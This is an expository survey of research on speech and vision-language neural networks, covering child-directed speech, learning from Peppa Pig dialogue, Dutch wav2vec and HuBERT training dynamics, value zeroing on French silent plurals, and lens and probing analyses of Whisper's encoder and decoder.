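Adults talk to young children in short, repetitive sentences with a high pitch and exaggerated intonation. Children who hear more of this child-directed speech tend to develop larger vocabularies, but that may be only because infants pay more attention to it than to other speech. A network is trained on whatever recordings it is given, so any advantage it gets from child-directed speech has to come from the speech itself.

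In *Learning to Understand Child-directed and Adult-directed Speech*, Gelderloos, Chrupała and Alishahi (2020) used recordings of caregivers talking to their children during play and to experimenters. They trained networks on 19,465 segments of either child-directed or adult-directed speech. Both kinds of segment lasted about 3.4 seconds on average, but the child-directed ones averaged 4.5 words and the adult-directed ones 9.5.

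Very little child-directed speech comes with images, so the researchers replaced the photographs with vectors that SBERT, a text model, computed from the transcripts. The network had to match each recording with its SBERT vector. The researchers acknowledge that this is a much closer link between speech and meaning than a child gets. They repeated the experiment with synthetic versions of the same sentences, all in the same six voices, which removed most of the acoustic difference but kept the difference in language. The table shows how often the correct vector ranked first among 1,000.

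| Training speech | Tested on speech to children | Tested on speech to adults |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, to children | 27% | 7% |
| Natural, to adults | 9% | 28% |
| Synthetic, to children | 82% | 57% |
| Synthetic, to adults | 68% | 83% |

The networks did about equally well on the kind of speech they were trained on, but those trained on speech to adults transferred better to the other kind. The networks trained on speech to children learned faster at first. After four passes through the data, they ranked the correct vector first for 12% of natural validation segments, against 10% for the networks trained on speech to adults. By the fortieth pass they had fallen behind, at 27% against 29%. With synthetic speech their early lead was wider (61% against 53%), but they again fell behind later.

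Because the pattern also appears with synthetic voices, Gelderloos and colleagues conclude that it comes at least partly from the language, not the sound. They suspect that the larger vocabulary and longer sentences of speech to adults are harder to learn but more useful in the end. The two sets had equal numbers of segments, but the speech to adults contained about 203,000 words and the speech to children about 97,000, so the better transfer could also come from having twice as many words to learn from. A comparison with equal numbers of words would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also caution that the test sets may differ in difficulty, which makes a difference of one or two points between them hard to interpret.

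### Learning from a cartoon

In *Learning English with Peppa Pig*, Nikolaus, Alishahi and Chrupała (2022) trained a network on dialogue from the British children's cartoon *Peppa Pig*. Captions describe what is in a picture, but people in ordinary conversation often talk about things that aren't there, as when Daddy Pig explains that the family must clean up before Mummy Pig sees the mess. Words in the dialogue therefore coincide with the things they refer to much less reliably than in a caption corpus. This is closer to a child's experience, but it makes the words' meanings harder to learn.

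Dialogue also gives the network other ways to match sound with pictures. When Peppa's brother George is on screen, the soundtrack is more likely to contain his voice. A network could use this to find the right clip without learning what any word means. Flickr captions don't have this problem, because the crowd workers' voices are unrelated to what the photographs show.

Nikolaus and colleagues dealt with this by training the network on ten hours of dialogue between the cartoon's characters and testing it on the narration. A single actor narrates the events, so the voice could not reveal who was on screen. The narration is also more descriptive than the dialogue, which makes it a better test of meaning.

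The training procedure cut the episodes into clips averaging 2.3 seconds, without regard to where words or sentences began. The network was trained to match the sound of each clip with its video, using the same margin loss as the image-trained networks. Its speech encoder was a wav2vec 2.0 model already trained on read English, and its video encoder was already trained to classify human actions. On the test narration, the right video ranked in the top ten out of 100 for 73% of the sound clips. Given two videos of equal length, the network chose the right one 91% of the time.

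A network could choose between two unrelated clips by recognising only one or two words, so the researchers built a stricter test with minimal pairs, phrases that differ in one word. They found clips with transcripts such as "Peppa loves jumping" and "George loves jumping". The network had to choose between the two videos twice, once given the sound of the first phrase and once given the sound of the second. A network that always chose the video of Peppa would be right in only one of the two trials and so would score 50%.

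The table gives the average accuracy for words that occurred in at least 100 pairs of trials. No adjective was frequent enough.

| Version of the network | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80% | 79% |
| Speech encoder not trained further on the cartoon | 72% | 71% |
| Video encoder without earlier training | 75% | 75% |
| Speech encoder without earlier training | 69% | 69% |
| Neither encoder with earlier training | 56% | 56% |
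| Complete, with video frames in random order | 79% | 78% |

The complete network learned something about the visual meaning of individual words, even though it rarely received them in isolation. Training the speech encoder further on the cartoon added about eight points, so the dialogue changed how the network represented speech. But without any earlier training, the network was only slightly better than guessing and some runs learned nothing, so ten hours of dialogue were not enough by themselves. Nikolaus and colleagues acknowledge that a child does not first learn from read speech and only later begin to see.

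Scrambling the frames hardly reduced the network's performance on verbs, so it may have recognised the postures or settings that go with a verb instead of the action. The clips in this test averaged only 0.44 seconds, or four to five frames, which leaves little movement to analyse. In longer clips, the order of the frames did help the network match speech with video.

Accuracy varied considerably between words. Among the easiest were *ice*, *box* and *sand*, which name things that were always visible and looked much the same each time. *House*, *car* and *cake* were the hardest. The narrator might say *house* over a view of the entrance or a room, or when someone was only talking about going there. Most of the narrated clips came from episodes whose dialogue the network had trained on, so the characters and settings had already appeared in its training data.

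### Pretraining on Dutch

Self-supervised models also allow comparisons between languages. The same six researchers wrote both *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* and *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure*. Two of them, Mohebbi and Shen, are at Tilburg.

The first study compared four wav2vec 2.0 models of the same design. One was trained on Dutch, one on English audiobooks, one on European Parliament recordings in 23 languages, and one on sounds other than speech. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 78 hours of Dutch read speech. The table gives the percentage of words that each fine-tuned model got wrong.

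| Pretraining audio | Hours | Audiobooks | Conversation | News and telephone speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 831 | 15.4% | 65.6% | 25.2% |
| 23 languages | 100,000 | 23.1% | 78.8% | 37.2% |
| English | 960 | 32.3% | 84.4% | 53.1% |
| Non-speech | 600 | 58.6% | 94.9% | 75.7% |

The multilingual model did worse than the Dutch model, even though it was trained on about 4,500 hours of Dutch, more than five times as much. The training data differed in speech style as well as language. The Dutch model's data included spontaneous conversation, while the other two speech models learned from audiobooks and parliamentary debates. The Dutch model's representations generally differed more from the others' for conversation than for audiobooks, which the researchers attribute to the style of the training speech.

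They also examined the models before fine-tuning, using several measures of how well each layer separates the sounds and words of Dutch. One was the silhouette score, which for each item is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other items in the same category and b is the average distance to items in the nearest other category. If recordings of *hart* ("heart") are 2 units apart on average and 5 units from the nearest other word, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. A score near 0 means that the categories overlap.

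The researchers calculated this score after compressing the vectors in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most and uses no labels. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses labels to find the directions that best separate the categories. For phonemes, the Dutch model's advantage was clear with LDA and an ordinary probe, but much less clear with PCA and the ABX test. For words, the advantage was visible with both PCA and LDA.

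This is probably because knowledge specific to Dutch phonemes occupies only a few directions, which distance measures can miss. The choice of method could therefore reverse what researchers conclude about whether a model has learned a particular language. The researchers cite an earlier study by Juliette Millet and Ewan Dunbar, which used a distance measure and found that the training language had little effect on how models distinguish native from foreign sounds.

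The four models represented Dutch about equally well at the output of the convolutional layers and began to differ in the transformer. The overall advantage for phonemes was small, which is unsurprising because Dutch shares many sounds with English and other European languages. It was more noticeable for sounds that English lacks, such as the diphthong in *huis* ("house").

### When structure appears during training

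In the second study, de Heer Kloots and colleagues trained six models on the same 831 hours of Dutch, two for each of three training objectives, and analysed each model every 1,000 training steps up to 100,000. Two models used the wav2vec 2.0 objective. The other four were HuBERT models, two from each of two training rounds. In the first round, a clustering program sorts short stretches of audio by their MFCCs, and the model learns to predict the cluster of each hidden stretch. In the second, the program sorts the same audio by the activations in the sixth layer of a first-round model, and a new model with random starting weights learns to predict those clusters.

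The researchers measured nine properties, from similarity to the MFCCs, through phonemes, syllables and words, to parts of speech and syntax. All the test recordings came from one male reader of Dutch audiobooks, so differences between voices could not affect the scores.

The first control was a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 100,000 steps on 900 hours of recorded sound scenes without speech. Even this model should separate a vowel from a fricative, because they sound so different. If it scores as well as a Dutch model, the Dutch model's score reflects general acoustic structure rather than anything learned from speech. An untrained network does not control for this, since it shows only what random weights preserve. At their best layers, the Dutch models scored higher than the control on every linguistic measure.

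As a second control, the researchers checked the structural probe against artificial trees that link each word only to its neighbours. In "the old dog slept", *the* and *old* both depend on *dog*, and *dog* depends on *slept*. A chain linking each word to the next contains *the*–*old*, *old*–*dog* and *dog*–*slept*, so it gets two of the three links right without using any grammar. The trees that the probe predicted for the Dutch models eventually matched the correct trees better than they matched the chains, while those for the non-speech model matched the chains better.

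The reversal is good evidence that the probe found more than word order in the Dutch models, but the probe may still have relied on word identity. The same doubt applies to the French study.

To compare the timing of the nine properties, the researchers fitted a curve to each set of scores:

f(x) = a / (1 + e^(−k(x − b))) + c

Here x is the training step, c is the starting level, a is the total rise, b is the step at which half the rise has occurred, and k sets how steep the rise is. They also noted when each score reached 95% of its maximum.

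In the wav2vec 2.0 models and the first-round HuBERT models, similarity to the MFCCs peaked first. Phonemes, syllables and words followed together, then parts of speech and syntax. In the wav2vec 2.0 model that the researchers describe in detail, most linguistic measures passed the non-speech control at around 10,000 steps, parts of speech at about 25,000 and syntax at about 50,000. When they continued training to 200,000 steps, only syntax still improved consistently. The two models trained with the same objective but different starting weights showed much the same order, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance in the starting weights.

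Word meaning and the distinction between homophones sometimes developed before word form, so the order is not a simple progression from small units to large ones. De Heer Kloots and colleagues think the main factor may be the length of speech that the model has to combine, since both syntax and parts of speech depend on neighbouring words. Another possibility is that a model must distinguish words before it can encode relations between them. The researchers propose testing this by suppressing word information during training and checking whether syntax still develops.

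In the second-round HuBERT models, the properties developed more in parallel. Both rounds predict categories, so that alone can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to the second round using clusters from an earlier model as targets. That model's sixth layer was no better than the non-speech control on parts of speech or syntax, but the second-round models did better than the first-round ones on every linguistic measure. The targets therefore don't need to encode much grammar for the model to learn some.

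### An independent study of English checkpoints

Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan followed wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT through training on 960 hours of English audiobooks. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* reports on two properties related to phonemes and three related to pitch and stress. They probed every layer with small neural classifiers, but used a regression network for absolute pitch. The table gives the score of the best layer in wav2vec 2.0. F1 combines the share of items a classifier finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

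| Property | After 100 steps | After 650,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme boundary (F1) | 0.65–0.68 | 0.79 |
| Pitch relative to the speaker's range (F1) | about 0.74 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Word stress (F1) | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Phoneme identity (F1) | about 0.18 | 0.83 |

Absolute pitch was also easy to predict early on, with the lowest layers explaining about 82% of its variation by 10,000 steps. Phoneme boundaries were easy to detect from the start, but phoneme identity took much longer. The results therefore don't divide into pitch and stress first and phonemes later, as one might expect from infants, who are sensitive to pitch well before they settle on the consonants and vowels of their language. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the order depends on how far a property is from the raw sound. A boundary usually coincides with a sudden change in the spectrum, whereas the same phoneme can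 sound different from one word to the next.

The English study also found that acoustic information came first, as in the Dutch study, but it complicates the explanation based on length. Boundaries and phoneme identity both concern short stretches of speech, so length alone can't explain why one took so much more training than the other. The English study did not test words or syntax, so it can't independently check the finding that syntax comes last.

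The two studies agree more closely about HuBERT. After 250,000 steps, phonemes were easiest to identify at layer 5 of the first-round model and layer 9 of the second-round model. The rounds differed only in their prediction targets, so the targets are the likely cause. Huo and Dunbar had reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when they compared HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0.

The English study had no non-speech control and trained each model only once. After 100 steps a network is still close to its random starting state, so the early scores for boundaries and pitch may come mostly from the architecture and the input rather than from learning. The stress data was only 4.6 minutes of speech. Comparing the two models' speed of learning by counting steps is also risky, because each wav2vec 2.0 step used nearly four times as much audio as a HuBERT step.

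## Tracing which words a speech recogniser relies on

A probe may show that the frames of a spoken word encode "plural", but not which other words supplied that information. Researchers have developed several scores for tracing such contributions in text. These scores are hard to check because usually nobody knows which words a model should rely on. Mohebbi and colleagues found a case in French spelling where this is known, and in 2023 they used it to test whether three of the scores also work on speech.

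### Silent plurals in French

Written French marks number on nouns, adjectives and verbs, but most of these endings are silent, so *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same. In "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), only the article reveals the number, since *les* has a different vowel from the singular *le*. A recogniser that spells *livres* correctly should therefore have relied on *les*. Mohebbi and colleagues call *les* the cue and *livres* the target.

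They searched the 26 hours of French test recordings in Common Voice for three patterns. They left out the training and validation recordings because developers had used them to fine-tune two of the models.

| Cue | Target | Example | Utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | Noun | *une vie* ("a life") | 720 |
| Pronoun | Verb | *ils ignorent* ("they do not know") | 257 |
| Determiner and noun | Verb | *les enfants se révoltent* ("the children rebel") | 23 |

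The researchers removed nouns whose plural sounds different, such as *œil* and *yeux* ("eye" and "eyes"), and kept only verb forms with silent endings. They also kept only utterances in which all five models spelled both the cue and the target correctly. This makes it more likely that the models used the cue, although a model could get many singular nouns right by default. Because the results cover only correct transcriptions, they do not show whether a model that wrongly writes *livre* did not use the cue or used it and still failed.

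The right answer is less certain for pronouns. *Il trouve* ("he finds") and *ils trouvent* ("they find") also sound the same, because the *s* of *ils* is audible only before a vowel, as in *ils ignorent*. The filters Mohebbi and colleagues list do not exclude such pairs. In these sentences, the written pronoun helps a model spell the verb, but its sound does not. The problem is rarer with determiners, which make up most of the data.

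### From text tokens to spoken words

All three scores measure how much one word contributes to the vector of another within a single layer. For speech, each score has to cover all the frames of a word, which the researchers located by forced alignment. If I is the set of frames in the target word i, and J the set of frames in another word j, the simplest score is the average attention weight:

S(i←j) = 1 / (|I| × |J| × H) × Σₙ Σₘ Σₕ αʰₙₘ

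Here n indexes the frames in I, m the frames in J and h the layer's H attention heads, and α is the weight that frame n gives to frame m.

A large weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies is small. Attention norm, the second score, therefore replaces α with the length of the weighted vector. A weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.2 contributes 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3.

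Both scores leave out the small network that follows attention in each layer. Value zeroing, the third score, includes it. A transformer layer computes three vectors for each frame. The query and the key determine the attention weights, and the value is what the layer adds up. The method sets the values of all frames in word j to zero, runs the layer again and measures how far the output vectors of word i have moved:

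S(i←j) = 1 / |I| × Σₙ d(x̃ₙ, x̃ₙ⁻ʲ)

where d is the cosine distance between the original output for frame n and the output without word j. Because the queries and keys stay the same, so do the attention weights. If the researchers had deleted the word from the layer's input instead, the weights of all the other words would have changed as well.

The same four researchers had introduced value zeroing for text in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). They hid one word in an English sentence, such as *these* in "Jeffrey has not passed these museums", and had BERT choose between *these* and *this*. Value zeroing gave the cue word, here *museums*, more weight than the other context-mixing scores did. Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers.

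Suppose *livres* covers three frames, and setting the values of *les* to zero moves their output vectors by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07. The score for *les* is the average, 0.06. Mohebbi and colleagues then divided each word's score by the sum for all words in the sentence, so that the scores add up to 1. The cue contribution is the cue's share of this total.

| Word | Value-zeroing score | Share |
|---|---|---|
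| *Elle* | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| *a* | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| *perdu* | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| *les* (cue) | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| *livres* (target) | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The cue contribution is 0.30. An even spread over five words would give 0.20.

The attention scores are averages per frame, so a word's length does not affect them directly. In this adaptation, value zeroing removes all of a word's frames at once, so a long word can have a larger effect simply because it has more frames to remove. Most cues here are short words such as articles, which makes a high score for them somewhat more convincing.

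The scores also depend on accurate alignment. If *les* lasts five frames and the aligner misplaces one boundary by two frames, the analysis either misses 40% of the word or includes part of its neighbour. In *ils ignorent*, the audible /z/ falls on the border between the two words. An aligner may assign it to the verb, in which case the target's own frames contain the information that was supposed to come from the cue.

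### Encoder-only models and Whisper

Mohebbi and colleagues tested three sizes of Whisper and two recognisers based on wav2vec 2.0, which have no decoder.

| Model | Encoder layers | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-base | 6 | Transcribed and translated speech |
| Whisper-small | 12 | As above |
| Whisper-medium | 24 | As above |
| XLSR-53 | 24 | Audio in 53 languages, then French transcription |
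| XLSR-1 | 24 | French audio, then French transcription |

In XLSR-53, the cue contributed most to the target in the middle layers, notably layers 10, 12 and 15. In a copy with random weights, the cue contributed little, and about equally in every layer. XLSR-1 showed the same pattern. Dugonjić and colleagues later found French parts of speech and grammatical heads easiest to decode in roughly the same middle layers.

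For Whisper, the researchers calculated scores between frames in the encoder, between written tokens in the decoder, and from the encoded audio to the written tokens. In the encoder of Whisper-medium, the cue contributed hardly more than in a random copy, apart from a slight rise in layers 19 to 21 and 23 to 24. In the decoder, the cue contributed strongly. At layer 10, for example, the vector for *trouve* in "On y trouve un aéroport" ("There is an airport there") depended heavily on *on*, and the vector for *aéroport* on *un*. The smaller versions of Whisper showed the same difference between encoder and decoder.

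Mohebbi and colleagues compared the sets of scores and concluded that the decoder gets grammatical number mainly from the article it has already written. They suggest that written tokens, which are not available to an encoder-only recogniser, are easier to use than encoded audio.

Attention norm and value zeroing largely agreed, although value zeroing showed a stronger reliance on the cue in Whisper's decoder. Raw attention weights, which several earlier studies of speech transformers had relied on, were nearly uniform and revealed little, as they had in text models.

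Value zeroing may miss some of the cue's influence in the upper layers because it removes only the cue's own frames. By layer 15, context mixing has spread information about *les* to neighbouring frames. If *livres* receives grammatical number from one of those frames, the score counts it as a contribution from a different word. So a low score in a late encoder layer is weaker evidence about the cue's influence than a high one.

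The two families also differ in training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the contrast is due to the decoder, although a decoder that can use the text it has already produced is a very plausible cause.

### Checking the scores with probes and silence

If the cue's grammatical number reaches the target in certain layers, the target's vectors should encode number more clearly from those layers on. Mohebbi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each layer to predict whether the target was singular or plural. In both XLSR models, accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers, notably at layer 10, where the cue contribution was also high. In Whisper-medium's encoder, accuracy rose gradually and then jumped at layer 20, within the range where the cue contribution had risen slightly.

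The probe was uninformative for Whisper's decoder, where accuracy was close to 100% but also very high with random weights. *Livre* and *livres* are spelled differently, so a probe on the decoder can succeed by recognising the written word.

To test whether the models use the cue to choose the spelling, the researchers removed it and measured how much the probability of the correct target word fell. If the probability of *livres* is 0.9 with the full input and 0.3 without *les*, the drop is 0.6.

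Replacing the cue with silence in the recording lowered the probability considerably for the XLSR models but made little difference for Whisper. For Whisper, replacing the written cue in the decoder's input with an unknown token lowered the probability considerably, even with the recording intact. Removing both the spoken and written cues had a similar effect to removing the written cue alone.

The most informative result is that, even with the recording intact, Whisper did not use the sound of *les* well enough to make up for the missing written word. The result with silence is easier to misread, because the decoder still received *les* as text, which in normal use it would have had to get from the audio. Whisper therefore needs the spoken article to write *les*, but hardly seems to need it again to spell *livres*.

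Mohebbi and colleagues silenced the target word as a control, but they describe no test in which they removed an unrelated word. An unknown token in the middle of a sentence is unusual input and may lower the model's confidence whatever word it replaces. Removing the verb *perdu* in the same way would show how much of the drop is specific to the cue.

The French test also has only one cue for each target. In many sentences, several words help determine the correct form, and they may conflict. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applies value zeroing to text with several cue words per target, but these studies include no comparable test on speech. Mohebbi and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only recognisers, so the results do not separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

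### Reading Whisper's encoder through its decoder

The cue scores trace one grammatical relation. To get a broader view of the encoder, Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, had Whisper's decoder transcribe from unfinished encodings. Their starting point was the logit lens, a text method that applies a language model's output layer to the vectors of earlier layers to see which words they favour. It cannot be applied directly to an encoder, whose vectors reach the output only through the decoder. DecoderLens therefore stops the encoder at layer i and passes that layer to the whole decoder:

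DecoderLens(w, i) = Dec( f( Enc(w)ᵢ ) )

where w is the input and f is the normalisation that the model usually applies to the last encoder layer. The method needs no further training and no labels.

The researchers took 100 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, French, Japanese and Arabic, and had Whisper both transcribe them and translate them into English. The table shows Whisper-medium's output for an English sentence about saving energy by "turning off gadgets that are not in use".

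| Encoder layers | Output |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | Nothing |
| 8–11 | Irrelevant text, often a single word such as "tornado" |
| 12–14 | Longer irrelevant sentences, some of them repetitive |
| 15–19 | The correct sentence, except for "not news" |
| 20 | The correct sentence, except for "not used" |
| 21–24 | The correct sentence |

Most sentences in all nine languages followed a similar course. Transcriptions became accurate at earlier layers than translations, which makes sense because translating requires more than recognising the words.

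In this example, the encoder had identified most of the words by layer 15 but needed five or six more layers to change "news" to "in use". The French study found the slight rise in cue contribution and the jump in number information at almost the same layers of the same model. This suggests that Whisper-medium's encoder identifies words first and makes more use of their context later, though one English sentence is weak evidence.

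A layer may still contain information about the words when its transcription is empty. The decoder learned to work with the last layer, and earlier layers may encode the same information in a form it cannot use, which Langedijk and colleagues call representational drift. The decoder also adds its own knowledge of language, as the fluent but irrelevant sentences from layers 12 to 14 show, so a correct word in the output may come partly from the decoder rather than the layer. The method is best used to identify what to investigate further, and the researchers recommend combining it with other methods. They also caution that they tested only models with fewer than 700 million parameters.

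### The same method on a larger Whisper

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) applied several methods from text research to Whisper-large-v3, which has about 1.5 billion parameters and 32 layers in both its encoder and its decoder. They also studied Qwen2-Audio, which combines the encoder of Whisper-large-v3 with a large language model as its decoder. The researchers work at the speech technology company aiOla, Bar-Ilan University and the Technion.

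Their "Encoder Lens" is essentially the same as DecoderLens, although they present it as an adaptation of a method for image generators. On 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese, encoder layers 0 to 22 of Whisper mostly gave empty output or punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes began correctly and then continued with something unrelated. A passage that starts "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom" at layer 26. From layer 27, the decoder repeated itself on about 60% of the recordings. Only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcriptions.

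Whisper-medium could produce most of a transcription after 15 of its 24 layers. The larger model could do so only much later, but the results for Qwen2-Audio suggest that its encoder does not do its main work that late. According to Glazer and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio uses the same encoder with unchanged weights, yet its decoder could transcribe reliably from the last five layers. In a Spanish example, it produced a nearly complete sentence from layer 30, where Whisper's own decoder repeated itself most. Much of the information was therefore already present at that layer, and the lens had partly measured how well each decoder handles unfamiliar input.

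Qwen2-Audio's decoder also failed, but differently, producing the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever their language. Glazer and colleagues suspect the model memorised it from a collection of acted emotional speech. An analyst who saw only the output from one early layer could easily mistake such a phrase for something the encoder had extracted from the recording.

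### Repetition and invented speech

Whisper sometimes repeats a word or phrase many more times than the speaker said it. For example, a speaker says "hey" ten times and the transcript contains hundreds. To find the cause, Glazer and colleagues collected 102 Japanese and English recordings that triggered this repetition. They changed the output of one decoder component at a time, either setting it to zero or replacing it with the component's output for a normal recording.

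Only changes to cross-attention, the part of the decoder that draws on the encoded audio, had a measurable effect. Replacing it in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Changing just one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1%. The researchers suggest that the decoder loses its position in the audio and then continues from the text it has already produced.

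This result might help developers fix the repetition. Glazer and colleagues say that developers could target these components without harming normal transcription, but they report no test of the changes on recordings that Whisper already transcribes well. It is also unclear how accurate the transcripts were once the repetition stopped.

Whisper can also produce fluent sentences when a recording contains no speech. The researchers trained linear probes on the decoder's vectors at the end of the transcript, using 400 recordings of speech and 400 of music, noise and other sounds, focusing on sounds that Whisper had transcribed as words. The probes distinguished speech from other sounds perfectly from layer 10 to layer 28. The decoder thus produced the words even though it contained the information needed to avoid the error.

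A similar probe separated Whisper's perfect transcripts of audiobooks from its worst ones with 93.4% accuracy at layer 22. Glazer and colleagues describe this as predicting hallucinations, but a transcript can have many errors without containing invented speech, and the probe may instead have detected difficult recordings. The dataset had a few hundred transcripts, and the probe reached 100% accuracy on its training data at several layers, so a larger test would be useful before anyone relied on it as a warning system.

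### Context in the encoder

The finding that bears most directly on the French study concerns words that sound alike but differ in how well they fit the sentence. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". When a model wrote the expected word, they blended the output of one component with its output for white noise:

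ã = (1 − α) × a + α × aₙₒᵢₛₑ

where a is the component's normal output and α sets the strength of the change. They then checked whether the model wrote the word that the voice had actually spoken.

| Result | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the expected word | 153 of 700 | 251 of 700 |
| Corrected by changing any component | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Corrected by changing the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
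| Corrected by changing the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

Surprisingly, adding noise to the encoder can make a transcription more faithful to the sound. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder, and not only the decoder, favours words that fit the context.

Another possible explanation is that noise in the encoder blurs the word *white*, which gives the decoder less reason to expect *rice*. The bias could then be in the decoder even though a change to the encoder removes it. For at least 120 of Whisper's 136 corrected sentences, changing either the encoder or the decoder was enough, so the results do not tie the bias to one part of the model. The researchers tried every component and do not report how often the same changes spoiled correct transcriptions. Adding noise only to the frames of *lice* would better test where the bias arises.

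As further evidence, Glazer and colleagues trained probes to tell categories of spoken words apart, such as fruits and clothing. Average accuracy was highest in the last encoder layer, at 85.6%. Part of this may be due to how the words sound, since countries were the easiest category and many of their names end in *-ia* or *-land*. The study has no comparison with an untrained encoder, and it is inconsistent about the number of category pairs. The main text reports 66, while the appendix reports 47 and lists 11 categories, which can form only 55 pairs.

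The two studies conflict less than they may seem to. Mohebbi and colleagues found only that Whisper's encoder contributes little to number agreement when the decoder has the written cue. In their probes, the gap between encoder and decoder was also narrower in larger versions of Whisper, and Whisper-large-v3 is larger than any version they tested. Preferring *rice* after *white* may also be easier than grammatical agreement, since an encoder could learn *white rice* as a common sequence of sounds. Repeating the French experiment on Whisper-large-v3, with the written article blanked out and the recording intact, would show whether the larger encoder passes on enough information for the decoder to spell *livres*.

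## Removing parts of the input, from captions to audio

Value zeroing removes a word inside one layer of a network. A simpler approach is to remove part of the input, run the whole network again and measure how much the result changes. The Tilburg group tried this on written captions in 2017 and on speech in 2025, and it worked far better on captions.

### Leaving words out of captions

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared networks that learned from the same written captions but had different tasks. Their main network, Imaginet, has two recurrent pathways. The visual pathway takes in a caption word by word and then predicts the vector that an image classifier computed for the photograph. The text pathway is a language model, which predicts the next word at each position. The two pathways share their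 word vectors but nothing else, and training minimises a combined loss:

L = α × L(text) + (1 − α) × L(image)

L(text) is high when the text pathway gives the actual next word a low probability. L(image) is the cosine distance between the predicted and actual image vectors. The researchers set α to 0.1, so the image loss has nine times the weight of the text loss.

They also trained two networks for comparison. One was a separate language model with its own word vectors. The other predicted the image from the sum of the word vectors, so word order did not affect its predictions. They trained all the networks on COCO captions and analysed them on the captions of 5,000 other COCO photographs.

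To measure how much a word matters, they left it out and compared the network's final vectors for the two versions of the caption:

omission(i, S) = 1 − cos( h(S), h(S∖i) )

Here h(S) is the vector at the end of caption S, and S∖i is the caption without word i. One of their captions is "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open". Suppose, with invented two-dimensional vectors, that the full caption gives (3, 4), the caption without *baby* gives (12, 5) and the caption without *with* gives (5, 12). The cosine for *baby* is (36 + 20) / (5 × 13) = 0.86, so its omission score is 0.14. The cosine for *with* is (15 + 48) / (5 × 13) = 0.97, so its score is 0.03.

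In the visual pathway, *baby* and *bed* had the highest scores for this caption, and the score for *laptop* was slightly raised. The full caption retrieved a photograph of a baby on a bed with a laptop, but without *baby* it retrieved one of a man lying on a bed. The text pathway's scores were spread more evenly over the caption. The separate language model's scores peaked at the same words as the text pathway's but varied more.

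An important word can still have a low omission score. Without *laptop*, the caption still contains *computer*, so the vector may change very little. Leaving out a word can also produce an ungrammatical caption, such as "a sits on a bed", and some of the change in the vector may come from the unfamiliar wording.

### Word classes and grammatical roles

In the visual pathway, omission scores were highest for nouns, followed by adjectives and then verbs. Most function words had little effect. The text pathway was sensitive to most kinds of word. The table shows which kinds mattered relatively more to each pathway.

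| | Visual pathway | Text pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Word classes | Nouns, adjectives, numerals, participles | Determiners, pronouns, prepositions, finite verbs |
| Grammatical roles | Subjects, direct objects, main words of sentences, adjectives and numbers that modify a noun | Determiners, prepositions, auxiliaries, conjunctions, possessives, adverbs, relative clauses |

Kádár and colleagues had expected higher scores for verbs, since descriptions of scenes usually depend on them. They suspect that predicting photographs is a poor way to learn verbs, and later work on image-trained speech networks is consistent with this. The other results matched their expectations, which they regard as validation of the method. This check is fairly convincing because all the networks received the same captions, so scores that reflected only the captions would not have differed between networks.

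The visual pathway might have learned only that some words matter more than others, wherever they occur. To test this, the researchers used linear regressions to predict the omission scores. They fitted the regressions to 100,000 of the roughly 260,000 caption words and tested them on the rest. The table gives the proportion of variance each regression explained.

| Network | Word only | Word and position | Word and grammatical role | All three |
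|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| Separate language model | 0.358 | 0.586 | 0.415 | 0.601 |
| Text pathway | 0.364 | 0.703 | 0.451 | 0.715 |
| Visual pathway | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.515 | 0.523 |

Position helped most with the two language models, where later words had more effect. This makes sense because the most recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. For the visual pathway, grammatical role was slightly more informative than position. Kádár and colleagues conclude that this pathway treats the same word differently depending on its role in the sentence.

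But the average effect is small. Position and role together raised the explained variance by 0.033 for the visual pathway and by 0.016 for the network that adds up word vectors, which can't represent sentence structure. The researchers attribute the second increase to words in the test data that were not in the regression's training data. Such words could also account for part of the increase in the visual pathway.

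The evidence is clearer for individual words such as *baby*, *clock*, *dog* and *zebra*, whose scores were among those that depended most on grammatical role. These words scored high as the subject or main word of a caption and low as the item after *and*, like *baby* in "A cow and its baby eating grass". *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016), an earlier version of the study, also looked at nouns that modify other nouns. Most, like *clock* in "a clock tower", had low scores. *Water* was an exception, probably because a water balloon looks different from other balloons.

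*Zebra* also scored high as a modifier, but only because the parser had mislabelled the subject as a modifier in phrases like "zebra browsing". The network treated *zebra* as the subject, so an analyst who trusted the parser would have counted this as an error by the network.

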